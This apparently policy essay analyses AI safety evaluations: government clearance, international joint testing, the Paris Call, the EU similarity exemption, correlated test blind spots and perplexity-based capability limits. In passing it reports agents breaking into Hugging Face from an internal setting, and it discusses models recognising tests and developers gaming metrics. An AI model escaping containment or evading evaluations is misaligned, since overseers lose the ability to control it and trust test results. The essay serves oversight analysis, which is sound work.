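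None of this shows that a government test made a rival go faster. Axios notes that Meta and SpaceXAI released updated models in the same week as GPT-5.6, but GPT-5.6 was approved only two days before its launch, too late to have prompted either release.

The approval of GPT-5.6 also shows how narrow such a clearance can be. Two days after the launch, agents running on Sol and an unreleased research model began breaking into Hugging Face. This doesn't prove that CAISI missed anything, because its results are private and the approval covered the public product, while the agents were running inside OpenAI with reduced safeguards. The executive order has the same limit, because its 30 days of access are timed to the developer's first release to trusted partners, and a model the company keeps for itself might never be released to them.

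### Tests shared between countries

Two close allies agreed to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet jointly. A larger group began work in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members include the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan and Singapore, but not China.

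By mid-2025 the network had run three joint exercises. In the first, three institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, whether it made up facts when summarising, and its abilities in several languages. The second focused on languages, and the third on AI agents, including their hacking abilities and their tendency to leak private information. The institutes mainly wanted to learn why different teams get different results from the same test. Results can depend on details such as the number of attempts a model gets.

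These exercises could not have cleared any model for release, because the institutes had no common danger threshold and the developers had already released the models. They matter as groundwork for countries to recognise one another's results, which requires knowing that a given score means the same in London as in Singapore.

Governments and companies signed the Paris Call on 9 November 2026. In the text, published as the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), they commit to a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models, with shared technical standards and tools. They also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository that could include testing protocols.

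The Call does not yet set a threshold for developers to pass. Developers promise to support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves a company room to decide that an evaluation isn't warranted. They also promise to have mechanisms for shutting down models, including during training and internal use, and to follow safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French safety group, has complained that the Call lacks teeth.

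Published lists of the signatories differ. Anadolu Agency's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026) gave six countries and ten companies, based on a Canadian statement, while the Dutch government lists nine of each. Both lists include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft but omit the United States, China, Google, Meta and xAI. So a common framework would leave out several of the companies most likely to undercut it.

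American secrecy may also limit the sharing of test results. Conner notes that it is unclear whether the unpublished US framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the British institute could lose early access to American models, and other countries would have to trust NSA results they could not examine.

#### The United States and China

There is no known test or threshold that the American and Chinese governments both recognise. CAISI has evaluated a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, but one country testing the other's products is closer to intelligence-gathering than to shared evaluation. TechSpot has reported a proposal for the two countries to warn each other about dangerous AI incidents. Such warnings would be useful, but they would come only after something had gone wrong.

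Scientists have agreed on more than governments have. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, a group that included leading Chinese and Western researchers agreed on red lines for AI systems, such as copying or improving themselves without human approval, helping people build weapons of mass destruction, and carrying out serious cyberattacks autonomously. The Shanghai laboratory's framework sets its own yellow and red lines for many of the same dangers. But agreeing on which test score counts as dangerous, and then letting the other side check it, is much harder than agreeing that cyberattacks are dangerous.

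### The European rule for similar models

The most explicit rule about reusing an earlier result is in the European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which developers can follow voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter lets a developer do less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, judged separately for each type of risk.

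The reference model has to meet several conditions:

- It was on the market before the Code's safety chapter appeared, or it has been through the full risk assessment, with the risk judged acceptable and a report sent to the EU's AI Office.
- The developer knows enough about its design, abilities and safeguards.
- There is no other good reason to think its risk is unacceptable.

The new model must then score no higher than the reference on suitable quick benchmarks, apart from negligible differences. The developer must also not foresee any materially different way for the model to cause harm, or know of any other difference that would materially raise the risk. If all this holds, the developer can skip the independent outside evaluation that the Code would normally require for that risk, and does not have to publish a summary of its report on the model.

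A developer can use a rival's model as the reference only if the developer has all the information it needs to carry out the full assessment itself, including the model's weights. This excludes nearly every closed model. OpenAI could not skip an outside evaluation by pointing out that Anthropic had released an equally capable model. A downloadable model might qualify if its maker had disclosed enough about it.

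In one case, a rival's release reduces a developer's duties more directly. The Code's commitment to secure models against theft does not apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. The reasoning is sound, since a thief would gain little. But it means that one company's decision to publish a powerful model, wise or not, reduces the security duties of every company with less capable models.

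The similarity rule is sensible for minor updates because it saves regulators a great deal of effort. But if the reference model's original assessment missed a dangerous ability, a later model with the same ability and the same scores on quick benchmarks will pass, and no outside evaluator has to examine it. The rule also disregards small increases in capability that do not materially raise the risk. Since a model that used the exemption could apparently become a reference in turn, a developer might make several small increases that add up to a large one.

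That last problem is possible but not established. Outsiders would struggle to count how often the exemption has been used, because the reports go to the AI Office and the exemption reduces what developers must publish.

### Predicted effects: one blind spot for everyone

Nobody has documented a dangerous ability that several companies missed because they used the same test. The likelihood of such a shared miss depends on how much the companies' mistakes overlap, and even a small overlap makes it much more likely.

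Suppose three developers each have a dangerous model, and each developer's test has a 30% chance of missing the danger. If the tests' errors are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. If the tests share the same blind spot, so that they all succeed or all fail, the chance is 30%. The table also shows two intermediate cases, in which the tests share a single outcome some of the time and are otherwise independent.

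| How often the tests share one outcome | All three miss the danger | At least one misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 2.7% | 66% |
| 20% of the time | 8.2% | 59% |
| 50% of the time | 16% | 48% |
| Always | 30% | 30% |

On average, 0.9 dangerous models get through in every row. Sharing a test doesn't change the average number of mistakes, only whether they happen together. As in the race models, mistakes that happen together are worse if one worried company could have held the others back.

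A shared test might also be better than separate ones. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* makes a version of this argument, pointing out that the US government has classified intelligence, secure computing and weapons expertise that no company can match. If pooling this knowledge cut the miss rate from 30% to 10%, the average number of dangerous models getting through would fall from 0.9 to 0.3. The chance of missing all three would still be 10%, nearly four times as high as with separate tests that each have a 30% miss rate.

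Most of the trouble comes from using a shared test in place of each developer's own. If each developer ran both tests and released a model only after it passed both, the chance of clearing all three dangerous models would fall to 0.8%, and the chance of clearing at least one would fall to 20%. Using both tests would also cause more false alarms. If each test clears 90% of safe models and their errors are independent, only 81% of safe models pass both. Companies in a hurry will be tempted to drop the test that causes them more trouble.

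Companies could also share results while keeping their methods separate. With three independent tests, there is a 97.3% chance that at least one detects the danger, and the developer that found it could warn the others to look again. The Paris Call's promise to publish findings would help. Its public repository of testing protocols is riskier. It would help weaker institutes catch up, but it could also lead everyone to test for the same things in the same way. The protocols may also end up in training data, which could make future models better at recognising a test.

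Rivals can make the same mistake without formally adopting a common test. The firm Irregular supplied the test environments in both Anthropic's and Meta's break-ins, although the fault was in containment, not in measuring ability. The September accord could produce more shared failures if its signatories all hire auditors from the same small pool.

### Predicted benefits of a common threshold

There is also a good case for common tests. A company that sets itself a strict threshold can lose customers to one that doesn't, which is much of the reason Anthropic gave for dropping its commitment to pause. If every developer had to meet the same threshold, none could gain an advantage by loosening its own. Anthropic's complaint about Fable 5 fits this argument, whatever its motives. If three other models behaved the same way, a rule that removed only Anthropic's model from the market did not protect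 the public well.

A shared record also lets outsiders compare models from different companies, which they can already do on a small scale. They know that Claude Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 at a long simulated cyberattack because AISI, the British institute, ran the same test on both. Company ratings alone would have given the opposite impression, since only OpenAI's model carried a warning label.

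A common test could also make it easier for several companies to stop together. When OpenAI restricted work on Astra, Anthropic could reasonably reply that the finding was about another company's model and threshold. Anthropic would have found that much harder to say if its own models had also failed a test that both companies had agreed on in advance. A common test would also have dealt with a weakness in Anthropic's promises about rivals, which depend on information that companies usually keep from one another.

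These last two arguments conflict slightly, because a threshold that makes a failure hard to explain away also makes a pass hard to question. No group of rivals has yet stopped work after failing a common test, so the claim that they would is as much a prediction as the claim that passing one would make them race.

#### OpenAI's proposal and Anthropic's reply

The most ambitious proposal for a common threshold came from OpenAI on 30 November 2026. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, want developers to agree on a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits would change over time.

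OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as unsure about the next piece of text as if it were choosing between eight equally likely options. Perplexity takes little compute to measure, gives a single number, and in past models has generally improved along with broader ability. Companies could measure it during training, well before release, which would include the internal models that most present arrangements don't cover.

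Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity leaves out much of what makes a model capable, that developers could easily game it, and that limiting it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

The last objection is probably the most serious. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at long tasks such as hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A developer at the agreed limit could therefore, without cheating, keep its model's perplexity where it was and put its effort into that kind of training. Cheating also looks easy, since a developer might train a model to predict the test passages slightly worse without weakening its programming skills.

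If Kaplan is right, signatories to a perplexity limit would all be relying on a test known to miss some dangerous abilities. A company could release a model that was dangerously good at hacking and truthfully say that it was within the limit its rivals had accepted. OpenAI's plan requires developers to show their safeguards only when a model reaches a limit, so it offers less protection against a model that becomes dangerous while still below one.

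This objection applies more to perplexity as a measure than to the idea of agreeing on limits. Developers could use perplexity to decide when a model needs closer examination, and still require separate tests of hacking, biology and AI research for models below the limit. They could also have an outside evaluator choose the text and keep it secret until the test, which would make the crudest forms of gaming harder. Neither change would stop a developer from shifting its effort to reinforcement learning, so any agreement would need a way to measure what that training adds.
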